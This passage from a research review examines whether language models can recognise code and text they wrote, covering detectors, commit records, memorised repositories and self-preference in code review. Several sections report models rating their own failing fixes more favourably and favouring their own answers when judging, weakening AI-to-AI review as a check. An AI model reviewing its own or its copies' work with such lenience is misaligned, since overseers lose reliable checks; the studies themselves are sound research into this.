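Here p_v is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and H was lower for each model on its own answers than on any other model's. In Llama 3.1 70B, this held even when the text appeared in the user's message, which is closer to how a model reads a file. The base version of Llama showed no such difference. Across several model families, the effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

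A different process seems to produce the model's explicit reports. The researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They found that the model based its report on what it had intended to say. In one case, the model chose which food to describe, and the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had written the start of its answer. Applying only the part of the replacement that tracked surprise and entropy did not change the report, while applying only the rest had the full effect.

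*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise describes models checking text against their earlier intentions, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way. This mechanism could not work for `parser.py`, because the model wrote that file in an earlier session. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and older models, and did not test sessions in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool output.

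### Training a model to recognise its own text

If a model has usable information about its style, a little further training might teach it to use that information in its answers. St. Amand and colleagues, whose tests of models without this training gave varied results, tested this by fine-tuning three smaller models. Fine-tuning is training a finished model on examples of a particular task. For each kind of text, they collected 100 labelled samples, half of them the model's own, and used 80 for training and 20 for validation.

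The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over several training runs. For the first four rows, the researchers trained the models on chats, using test formats other than the one in the row. For the last four rows, they trained the models on pairs from other kinds of text.

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
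| One answer, user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Two answers, own turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| One answer, own turn | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Chats | +15 | +30 | +18 |

Training usually carried over to new test formats, most of all for Qwen, but less reliably to code. Training on prose made Qwen much better at recognising its own programs, had no effect on Llama and made GPT-OSS worse. With only three models and small training sets, the results show that transfer to code is possible, but not how common it is. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness here either, so the models may have learned to use differences in those.

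Learning to claim their own text also made the models prefer it. When the researchers asked which of two answers was better, the rate at which models chose their own rose by a median of 25 percentage points. The researchers then had each model rank its own answers alongside those of other models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. After training on pairs of chats, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on other kinds of text, including code, had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama, however, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. The researchers did not check whether any of these changes made the rankings less accurate.

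In a control experiment, St. Amand and colleagues tested whether a model trained to claim another model's text as its own would also come to prefer that text. After being trained to claim Qwen's text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on AlpacaEval. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. They reason that if training had only made the judges more sensitive to style, their preference would not have shifted towards the model whose text they had learned to claim.

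The control also shows that a model can learn to call another model's text its own, so success after fine-tuning does not prove that it already knew its own style. There is also a simpler explanation for the change in preference. A model trained to pick Qwen's answer from a pair may keep picking it when asked about quality, whatever it has learned about authorship. The shift was largest after training on pairs in the user's message, the format closest to the judging task, which fits this explanation. Training a model to pick Qwen's text when asked "Which answer did Qwen write?" would help to test it. If the model's preference shifted just as much, the claim of authorship would not be needed to explain the change.

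## Files a model edited but did not write

When a model only fixes a bug in a file that a person wrote, most of the file is still in that person's style. The model may also have imitated that style in its fix, and later changes may have removed some of what it added. Most of the evidence on edited code comes from detectors trained to separate AI code from human code. This evidence shows how much of a trace an edit leaves, but not whether the model that made the edit would recognise it as its own.

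### A few lines in a long file

An invented example shows how the rest of a file can hide an edit. A judge reads a file of 400 lines and adds up the evidence that a particular model worked on it. Each line by that model adds 0.1 units of evidence on average, and each line by anyone else adds zero on average. Every line also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model wrote k of the n lines that the judge sees, the signal-to-noise ratio is:

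ratio = 0.1k / (0.5√n)

| What the judge sees | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines, all by the model | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 400 lines, 20 by the model | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Only the model's 20 lines | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the judge answers "yes" whenever the total is more than half the expected signal. The colleague's 380 lines add most of the noise but no signal. The model would have to write 100 of the 400 lines for the ratio to reach 1.

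The formula also assumes that lines are independent, which is unrealistic because neighbouring lines share names and style. If the noise were identical within each group of four lines, all three ratios would halve. The edited file's ratio would still be one twentieth of the fully written file's.

The figure of 0.1 units per line may be too low for a good judge. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier separated some pairs of models almost perfectly on programs averaging 7 to 20 lines. But those programs were complete solutions, and the classifier did not have to find them inside someone else's file.

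### How well detectors find AI edits

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector that works much like the judge in the example. They trained one copy of a small code model further on AI-written files and another on human-written files. The detector scores each token by how much more likely the first copy finds it:

s_t = ln p_AI(x_t | x_<t) − ln p_human(x_t | x_<t)

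A token with a probability of 0.6 under the AI copy and 0.3 under the human copy scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The file's score is the average over all its tokens.

The researchers tested this detector and several conventional classifiers on files from public repositories. Models had rewritten some files completely, while in others they had finished the code, filled in gaps or refactored it. The strongest conventional classifier had an AUROC of 94.5% to 96.3% on fully AI-written files, where 50% is chance. Its AUROC fell to 64.7% and 56.5% on files that a model had finished or filled in.

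To measure the effect of the surrounding human code, Xu and colleagues also scored the AI-written lines alone and compared them with the same part of the original human file. The table gives their own detector's AUROC on files that a model had finished or filled in, grouped by the median length of the AI-written passages. The files averaged about 90 lines.

| Length of AI passages | Whole file | AI lines only |
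|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 lines | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| 5 to 9 lines | 56.1% | 65.4% |
| 10 to 24 lines | 63.0% | 77.1% |
| 25 lines or more | 77.5% | 88.8% |

Removing the human code made passages easier to identify at every length, consistent with the invented example. But passages of up to four lines were still hard to identify even on their own, so a model's edits would be hard to recognise if it changed only a few lines.

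In practice, nobody marks the AI-written lines in advance. Scoring a file by the 128-token stretch that looked most AI-written worked about as well as averaging scores over the whole file. Training an extra component to score eight-line blocks did better, raising average AUROC on partly AI-written files from 70.7% to 76.1%.

Judging individual lines also produces many false alarms. On repository code from before 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files but 17.3% of lines. At that rate, it would flag about 66 of the colleague's 380 lines, more than three times the number of lines the model wrote.

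In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) found line-by-line detection similarly difficult. They had three open models replace selected parts of human-written Python files, using short descriptions of what each part should do. The better of two existing detectors reached an F1 of only 0.56 on individual lines. Xu and colleagues' detector later reached 0.625 on the same collection, but its AUROC for single lines was 58.9%. The typical AI passage in the collection was two lines long.

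A judge could identify an author more accurately by combining several of that author's edits. In *Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017), a classifier chose which of 106 human programmers had written each code fragment from shared C++ projects. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines, and the classifier named the right programmer for about 73% of them. Its accuracy rose to 95% when it combined its results for two fragments by the same person, and to 99% with fifteen.

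In the invented example, fifteen separate 20-line edits would give a ratio of about 3.5 if the judge saw only those lines. But Dauber and colleagues' classifier had many labelled fragments by each programmer, and version-control records had already separated and grouped the fragments it had to attribute. A model that opens one file has neither of these advantages.

### What an edit leaves behind

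Xu and colleagues argue that each line of an AI passage in a human file is also weaker evidence than a line in a file written entirely by AI, because the model copies the names and layout around it. Even passages of 25 lines or more, scored alone, were harder to identify than complete AI-written files, which fits their argument. But complete files are also longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation.

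When editing code, some models rewrite it in their own style. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write versions of Rust functions from real projects, then make the same requested changes to their own and each other's versions. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed `tmp_dir` to `td` in a function written by Qwen3.5, although the task did not require it. A change like that adds to the evidence of which model edited the file.

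The researchers measured each edit by the number of characters it changed, ignoring comments and formatting. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. Asking for the smallest possible edit did not reliably reduce edit size. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not make smaller edits to its own code.

This behaviour could be a sign of recognition, even if the model cannot say who wrote the code. But a model may also need to change less when a function already follows its usual approach to the problem, whether or not it recognises the style. The sets of functions also differed, because each model contributed only those it had implemented successfully. Olmo3 7B contributed 68 and Qwen3.5 contributed 549.

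The results also suggest that a second model could erase much of the first one's style. Zhong and colleagues had each editor return the whole function, so it could rewrite code that didn't need to change. A coding tool that lets the model replace only selected lines would probably limit such rewriting.

Automatic formatters may weaken detection less than expected. Xu and colleagues removed all indentation and blank lines from their test files and reduced every other run of spaces to one. Their detector's average AUROC fell by only 3.5 points, and AUROC rose slightly on files where a model had filled gaps. Real formatters may also change punctuation, such as quotation marks, which they did not test.

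A reviewer who deletes the model's comments could remove more of the usable evidence. Without comments, average AUROC also fell by only 3.5 points, but when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human files, the share of AI files it caught dropped from 47.1% to 21.4%. The detector evidently relied on comments in many of the clearest cases.

### Edited prose

Better evidence of what language models themselves can detect comes from prose. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose, and which of them had supplied its ideas. The leading models correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 96% to 99% of fully AI texts, but in only 77% to 81% of texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas or edited from a person's draft. They still did much better on this second group than ProseLens, a trained detector, which scored 48.2%.

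Some of those errors are hard to count as failures. Desai and colleagues labelled human text as AI prose if it had passed through a model, and the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or 15 words in a text of 750. A model that called such a text human would be wrong under this definition, even though a human had written nearly every word.

Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it made this argument about texts in the second group, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But the dates do not seem to have determined its verdicts. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, Opus changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

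The closest experiment to the edited-file problem used stories rather than code. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, had the same model or another one change part of it, and then asked the first model to find the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. Accuracy fell as stories grew longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

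This is the reverse of the `parser.py` case, because the model had written most of the text and its task was to find someone else's contribution. The task also made clear that there was a change to find. A changed passage may stand out because it fits the plot badly, which any careful reader could notice. The results of Zhu and colleagues would be stronger evidence of self-recognition if unrelated models did worse on the same stories.

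Without such a prompt, models rarely report that someone has altered their text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as 19 open-weight models answered simple questions. The words that followed became less predictable to every model on average, but fewer than 0.1% of the answers mentioned that someone had substituted a word. Some models called the odd word a typo or a joke of their own. Cetoli never asked the models about tampering, so the result doesn't show whether they could detect it if asked.

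### A direct test

There seems to be no published test in which researchers show a model a source file and ask whether it edited that file. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) includes a related task in which a model classifies the changes developers made. The prompt includes earlier versions of the code, so the model can compare versions and need not recognise anyone's style.

A direct test could build on the work of Zhong and colleagues, who already had several models make the same changes. It would need four steps.

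1. Collect human-written files that are newer than the models' training data, each with a requested change and tests to check it.
2. Have two models make the change separately. Keep pairs in which both edits pass the tests and alter a similar number of lines.
3. Run the same formatter on both versions, and remove commit histories, bylines, dates and comments that name a tool.
4. Ask each model which version it edited. In separate sessions, show it one file at a time and ask whether it edited that file.

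Edit size matters because some models change much more than others. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, Olmo3 7B's edits to code by Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS were about twice as large as the other models'. A judge that had made the larger edits could then succeed by always claiming the more heavily altered version, without recognising its own style. As with complete programs, averaging the two editors' scores would cancel any preference they share.

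The pairwise version would be much easier than the individual one. Both files contain the same 380 unedited lines, so a judge can ignore them and compare only the lines that differ. With the invented numbers above, a judge could choose correctly in about 74% of pairs but would have a balanced accuracy of 54% on single files. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these scores from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 33 pairs but about 1,200 single files.

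Researchers could also show the single files again with the changed lines marked. If the model then did better, its main difficulty would have been finding the edit. If it still failed, a classifier trained on the changed lines could help show whether they contained enough evidence of who wrote them. The same models should also judge files they wrote in full, because a model that cannot recognise a complete file of its own is unlikely to recognise a 20-line edit.

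## Style, memory and records in public repositories

If Claude is asked whether it wrote `parser.py`, a file in a public repository, and correctly answers "yes", it may have recognised its style. It may also have relied on records or memory of the file from training, or it may answer "yes" for most files. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of recognition from style unless the test rules out these alternatives.

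### How coding agents mark their commits

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how agents can identify themselves in commits. An agent may add a "Co-authored-by" line, known as a trailer, to the end of the commit message. Less often, the agent appears as the commit's author. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

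An agent working in the repository can read these marks with `git log`. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, so Claude could use it to trace a line of `parser.py` to a commit with its own name in the trailer.

Configuration files such as `CLAUDE.md` are weaker evidence. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that such a file does not show that the agent made any commits, since developers may have set up the tool and hardly used it. The researchers therefore searched the commits for agents' names and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. But a model that sees `CLAUDE.md` in a repository has some reason to guess that Claude wrote part of the code.

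A missing trailer doesn't show that a person wrote the code. Claude Code's users can replace its attribution with any text, and users of Cursor, another coding tool, can switch its trailer off, according to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026). The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming GitHub's Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. Horikawa and colleagues also cite a check of AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, which are changes proposed for a project's maintainers to review. Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human, 5.0% explicitly named an agent.

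Sometimes the records can't settle whether AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. None of its commits named an agent, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion.

Where a trailer exists, it covers the whole commit, which may include lines the developer wrote. It may also name only the tool rather than the model. Copilot and Cursor let users choose between models from several companies, so "Copilot" in a trailer does not identify the model that wrote the code.

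### What pull requests and commit messages reveal

Agents also differ in how they describe their changes. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests to identify which of five agents made each one: OpenAI's Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, pull requests and code, and reached an F1 of 97.2%.

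That average weights each agent by its share of the pull requests, and Codex submitted 65% of them. The unweighted average over the five agents is about 89%. Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, was the hardest to identify. The classifier correctly identified 57% of them and attributed 137 to Devin.

The share of multi-line commit messages was by far the most useful feature. Code features mattered less overall, although the frequency of conditional statements and comments best distinguished Claude Code from the other agents. Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), removed the marks agents use to identify themselves and reached much the same result. A classifier using only pull request and commit text did nearly as well as one that also used the code.

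Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder test, using single commits from repositories that the classifier had not seen in training. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, labelled them using the agents' marks, and then removed those marks from the text. The table shows how well a classifier based on TF-IDF values separated agent commits from human ones.

| What the classifier saw | Human commits used for comparison | AUROC |
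|---|---|---|
| Message and changed code | All | 85.9% |
| Message only | All | 85.9% |
| Changed code only | All | 71.6% |
| Changed code only, Copilot | Similar size | 54.5% |
| Changed code only, Claude Code | Similar size | 53.3% |

Adding the code to the message did not improve the result. Much of the signal came from message length, since the typical Claude Code message had 73 words and the typical human message in the same repositories had 10. For the last two rows, the researchers paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, language and month whose message and change were similar in size. With this pairing, the changed code gave the classifier almost no information about who had made the change.

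These scores are far below those of classifiers on complete programs, perhaps partly because a commit may change only a few lines. Some commits labelled human may also contain unmarked AI code, because the label means only that the researchers found no sign of an agent or other bot.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on a smaller sample. Without examples or training for the task, it reached an AUROC of 79.7%, about the same as the TF-IDF classifier's 79.9% on the same commits. This is not evidence of self-recognition, because the task was to tell agents from people, the model could read the commit messages, and the study left out OpenAI's own agent, Codex.

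### How AI code differs in real repositories

The largest study of the code itself, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers found AI-generated code through comments in which developers admitted using AI. They searched GitHub for 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT", each combining one of six linking words with the name of one of eleven AI tools. They then used rules, a language model and manual checks to remove comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason, which left 19,816 files.

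A comment may refer to a single function or to the whole file, so the researchers used its position and wording to work out which code it described. They checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand and judged that 87 of the functions and 98 of the files had been correctly identified. They compared this code with human code of similar length in the same language and repository, from a nearby folder where possible. To avoid unmarked AI code, they took the human samples from before the repository's first known AI commit.

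Mao and colleagues measured 77 properties of the code and found mostly small differences. They report many of these as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For Python classes, measures of complexity and of links to other classes had d values of at most 0.13. If a measure is normally distributed and has a d of 0.13, a random class from the group with the higher average will have a higher value than a random class from the other group only about 54% of the time.

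AI files had a higher proportion of comments than human files, which may be partly because the study found every AI sample through a comment. In the human code, 27.6% of lines were duplicated, compared with 14.3% in the AI code. Almost all of that difference came from duplication between files, which a model that reads only one file could not see.

The researchers suggest that developers revise AI code to fit the project before they commit it, which would make its author harder to recognise. But small average differences between AI and human code don't rule out large differences between models. If one model comments heavily and another hardly at all, their average may be close to the human one. A classifier can also combine many weak cues, as Barkhordar and Thapa's did with short runs of characters.

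### Remembering a repository from training

A model version that has memorised a file from its training data almost certainly did not write that file, because its training ended before it was used to write code. The exception is a model that its developer has trained further under the same name. An earlier model from the same family could have written the file, and if the training data included the commit history, the later model may have learned who wrote it.

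The best evidence of how much models remember comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to resolve real issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from twelve public Python projects. Researchers check each fix by running tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers reviewed.

One way to look for memory is to ask a model which file contains a bug without showing it the repository. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) used this test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* and argued that SWE-bench scores may overstate what models can do. A correct answer might still be a guess, since an issue about `ModelBackend.authenticate()` suggests a file that deals with authentication. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, therefore gave two Claude models the same task on two other collections of bugs.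 If the models were only guessing from the issue text, they should do about as well on these as on SWE-bench, provided the issues are equally informative.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often such memories appeared. They revealed each issue to the model piece by piece, without giving it access to the repository, and human experts checked its answers for specific details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model tested, the experts found such details in more than 65% of the 500 problems, and parts of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%.

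OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of how exact this memory can be. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 could see the original fix and could have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for them.

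People wrote the fixes that these models recalled. A model can therefore memorise code almost word for word without having written any of it, and it will wrongly claim such code as its own if it treats familiarity as a sign of authorship. A model may also fail to use a fix it has memorised. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes models that did not apply a memorised fix in the right place because they had misidentified where the bug was.

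### Controls that isolate style

The simplest way to control for memory of training data is to use code that is unpublished or newer than the model's training data. The project should be new as well as the file, because a recent file in Django, a well-known web framework, still contains names that appear many times in the training data.

Where only older code is available, researchers can disguise it. Chen and colleagues did this to find out how much models relied on memory to solve SWE-bench problems. They renamed files, classes and functions throughout each repository, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The four models they tested solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer problems after these changes.

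To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that the earlier drop came from lost familiarity, though 19 solved problems from one model are limited evidence.

Renaming lowered the models' scores more than any other single change made to disguise the code, so names appear to be the main cue to a familiar project. But the choice of names is also part of an author's style, so a self-recognition test that replaces them all removes some of the evidence it is meant to measure. This is a good reason to use new code instead.

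To remove records, researchers have to delete configuration files, pull-request text, and comments that name a tool, as well as the commit history. Some traces are easy to overlook, such as the line "Initial plan", which often appears in Copilot's commit messages but does not name Copilot. When Horikawa and colleagues left these lines and the co-author trailers in place, their classifier's AUROC on Copilot commits of matched size rose from 73.7% to 90.7%.

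Commit dates can also provide clues to authorship. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues used to test their classifiers over time, Claude Code's share rose from 0.3% to 10.8% by August 2026. A judge that knew only a file's commit date could therefore make a better guess about whether Claude wrote it.

The last control is to include matched code by other models, as in the test proposed above for edited files. Without it, a judge may succeed by recognising the kind of task developers give to a particular agent rather than the agent's style.

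Researchers could also attach false records to test directly whether a judge relies on them. The table shows how Claude would answer "Did you write this?" if it relied only on style or only on the trailer.

| Who wrote the code | Name in the trailer | Answer from style | Answer from the trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | Another model | Yes | No |
| Another model | Claude | No | Yes |
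| Another model | Another model | No | No |

A repository with accurate trailers contains only the first and last cases, where both methods give the same answers. The methods give different answers only in the two cases with false trailers.

### What a "yes" is worth when few files are the model's own

Even with these controls, the value of a claim depends on how many of the files the model wrote. In Barkhordar and Thapa's test on DS-1000, where a third of the samples were Grok 4 Fast's own, a "yes" from Grok raised the probability that it had written a sample from 33% to 38%. Suppose instead that Grok had written 5% of the files in a repository and said "yes" at the same rates, 89% for its own code and 72% for the rest. The 5% is an assumption, and the rates could be quite different on full source files. The probability after a "yes" would be:

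(0.89 × 0.05) / (0.89 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.95) ≈ 6.1%

The answer raises the probability by about one percentage point. A "no" would lower it from 5% to about 2.0%.

If Grok had written 50 of the 1,000 files in a repository, it would correctly claim about 45 of them and wrongly claim 684 of the other 950. A judge that claimed 72% of all files at random would be right about 36 of the 50, so Grok's ability to tell its own code apart would account for only about nine of its 45 correct claims.

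At this 5% share, half of the judge's "yes" answers would be right only if it said "yes" to its own files at 19 times the rate it did to others. If it said "yes" to 89% of its own files, it could say "yes" to no more than 4.7% of the others.

The commit study by Horikawa and colleagues shows the same problem in a dataset where the measured share of agent commits was 5.9%. The TF-IDF classifier that used both message and code found about half of the agent commits, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of human commits, which made up two thirds of all flagged commits because human commits were so much more common.

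Records can change the estimated probability that Grok wrote a file far more than Grok's answer does. If the commit history showed that Grok had written half of the files, a "yes" at the same rates would be right about 55% of the time, five percentage points more than the history alone would suggest.

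## What recognition would change in work on shared code

If a model could recognise its own code, it might review that code too leniently. Coding agents already review many changes written by the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 had received an AI review. In 208,145 of those, the same product had written and reviewed the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of agents' pull requests that received any review.

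A lenient review does more harm if the reviewer can also approve the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly all internal pull requests but do not approve them, while GitHub's reviewer agent can approve changes.

### Choosing the better of two programs

Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether models favour their own code when they aren't told who wrote it. The model acting as judge was given two solutions to an MBPP exercise, one of them its own, and had to pick the better one. Its instructions were to consider correctness first and to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness.

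A model that often picks its own solution may simply have written the better one. The researchers therefore had both authors, X and Y, judge the same pairs, and took the difference:

Δ = P(X's solution chosen | X judges) − P(X's solution chosen | Y judges)

If both judges think equally well of X's solutions, Δ is zero, however good those solutions are. It is positive if X favours its own code, if Y favours its own code, or both. To separate the two, a neutral model Z judged the same pairs:

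Δ_X = P(X's solution chosen | X judges) − P(X's solution chosen | Z judges)

Δ_Y = P(X's solution chosen | Z judges) − P(X's solution chosen | Y judges)

These two add up to Δ. The table shows how often each judge chose X's solution, with the neutral judge in brackets.

| X and Y | Code | X judges | Neutral judge | Y judges | Δ in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Original | 75.2% | 63.4% (Gemini) | 64.2% | +11.0 |
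| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 45.9% | 48.6% (DeepSeek) | 45.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | Original | 66.3% | 72.9% (Haiku) | 61.6% | +4.7 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Original | 70.9% | 70.5% (Gemini) | 71.8% | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Normalised | 47.8% | 48.9% (Gemini) | 43.5% | +4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Normalised | 57.4% | 55.4% (DeepSeek) | 57.9% | −0.5 |
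| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | Normalised | 44.3% | 42.5% (Haiku) | 40.2% | +4.1 |

Self-preference was clear only when Haiku compared its own solutions with DeepSeek-V3's. Haiku chose its own solution 11.8 points more often than Gemini chose Haiku's. Differences in correctness do not explain this gap, which was still 11.4 points on the 228 pairs in which both solutions passed their tests or both failed.

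Much of Haiku's preference for its own code was a preference for documentation, which it had been told to ignore. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when comparing code by Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. Haiku showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is documented just as thoroughly.

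The neutral judge's own preferences can make the other judges look biased. In the third row of the table, DeepSeek-V3 seems to favour its own code by 11.4 points and Gemini to disfavour its own by 6.7, but the neutral judge there was Haiku, which favours documented code more than either of them. Haiku's 11.8 points likewise depend on Gemini's preferences, whereas the combined figure of 11.0 does not.

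After normalisation, Haiku chose its own solution about one point less often than Gemini did, and none of the remaining differences was significant. Haiku's preference for documentation could therefore explain both why it favoured its own code over DeepSeek-V3's and why it could identify that code. In a repository where every function has a docstring, this preference would have little effect.

Names and comments can sway a model's judgement of code it did not write. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six models whether human-written contest programs were correct, before and after changes that did not affect what the programs did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19.3% of the wrong Python programs in their original form, 34.7% when a comment at the top read "correct code", and 31.0% when random letters replaced the variable names. A comment that misdescribed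 the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 60.5%.

Newer models have since replaced all six judges and may be less affected by such changes. But replacing the names alone changed the verdicts, so normalising code before a review cannot be assumed to be neutral.

### Reviewing a single change

A pull request reviewer normally sees one proposed change, with no alternative beside it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for SWE-bench issues and rate how correct the fixes were. The models saw the same fix either in the user's message in a new session or as their own earlier turn.

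In a new session, GPT-5's ratings separated its working fixes from its failing ones with an AUROC of 99%. The AUROC fell to 92% when the fix appeared as GPT-5's own earlier turn, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in a single response. It fell mainly because GPT-5 rated its failing fixes more favourably. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's fixes, and its AUROC stayed at 99% even when they appeared as Sonnet's own turn.

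Telling a model who wrote the code had much less effect. On a set of insecure code changes, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the change to that model, to another model or to nobody.

Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own answers in some way, because the effect was much weaker when another model had written the code. Familiarity could also explain the effect without any recognition. Either way, the bias could make checks less reliable when a model reviews the work of its own copies.

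For `parser.py`, these results are fairly reassuring. The model opens the file in a new session, as outside material, and GPT-5 judged its own fixes well in that format. A byline naming Claude would probably have little effect on the review. The bias is a greater concern when an agent writes and reviews a change in the same session.

Using a different model as the reviewer might help, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song could not verify the records of Opus's reviews. Because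 the errors were planted, the experiment also does not show whether Opus overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real mistakes made by language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running the code and returned a final version of each solution. The prompt did not say which model had written the solution.

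| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Both models fixed some of their own bugs. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 wrong solutions, and Claude fixed 26 of them. Each model fixed three of Claude's ten wrong solutions. The larger difference was in how often they broke working solutions. GPT-5.5 broke 7% of its own and 12% of Claude's, while Claude broke 3% of its own and 6% of GPT-5.5's.

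Both models therefore did less damage to their own code, much as the models tested by Zhong and colleagues tended to make smaller edits to theirs. A model could do either without recognising who wrote the code, and the damage result is based on small counts.

Reviews on GitHub show no sign that products are more lenient towards their own work. Three of the four reviewing products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on pull requests by the same product than on those by others. However, a minority of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of this difference, and the researchers did not match the two groups for size or language. A product may also use different models to write and review code.

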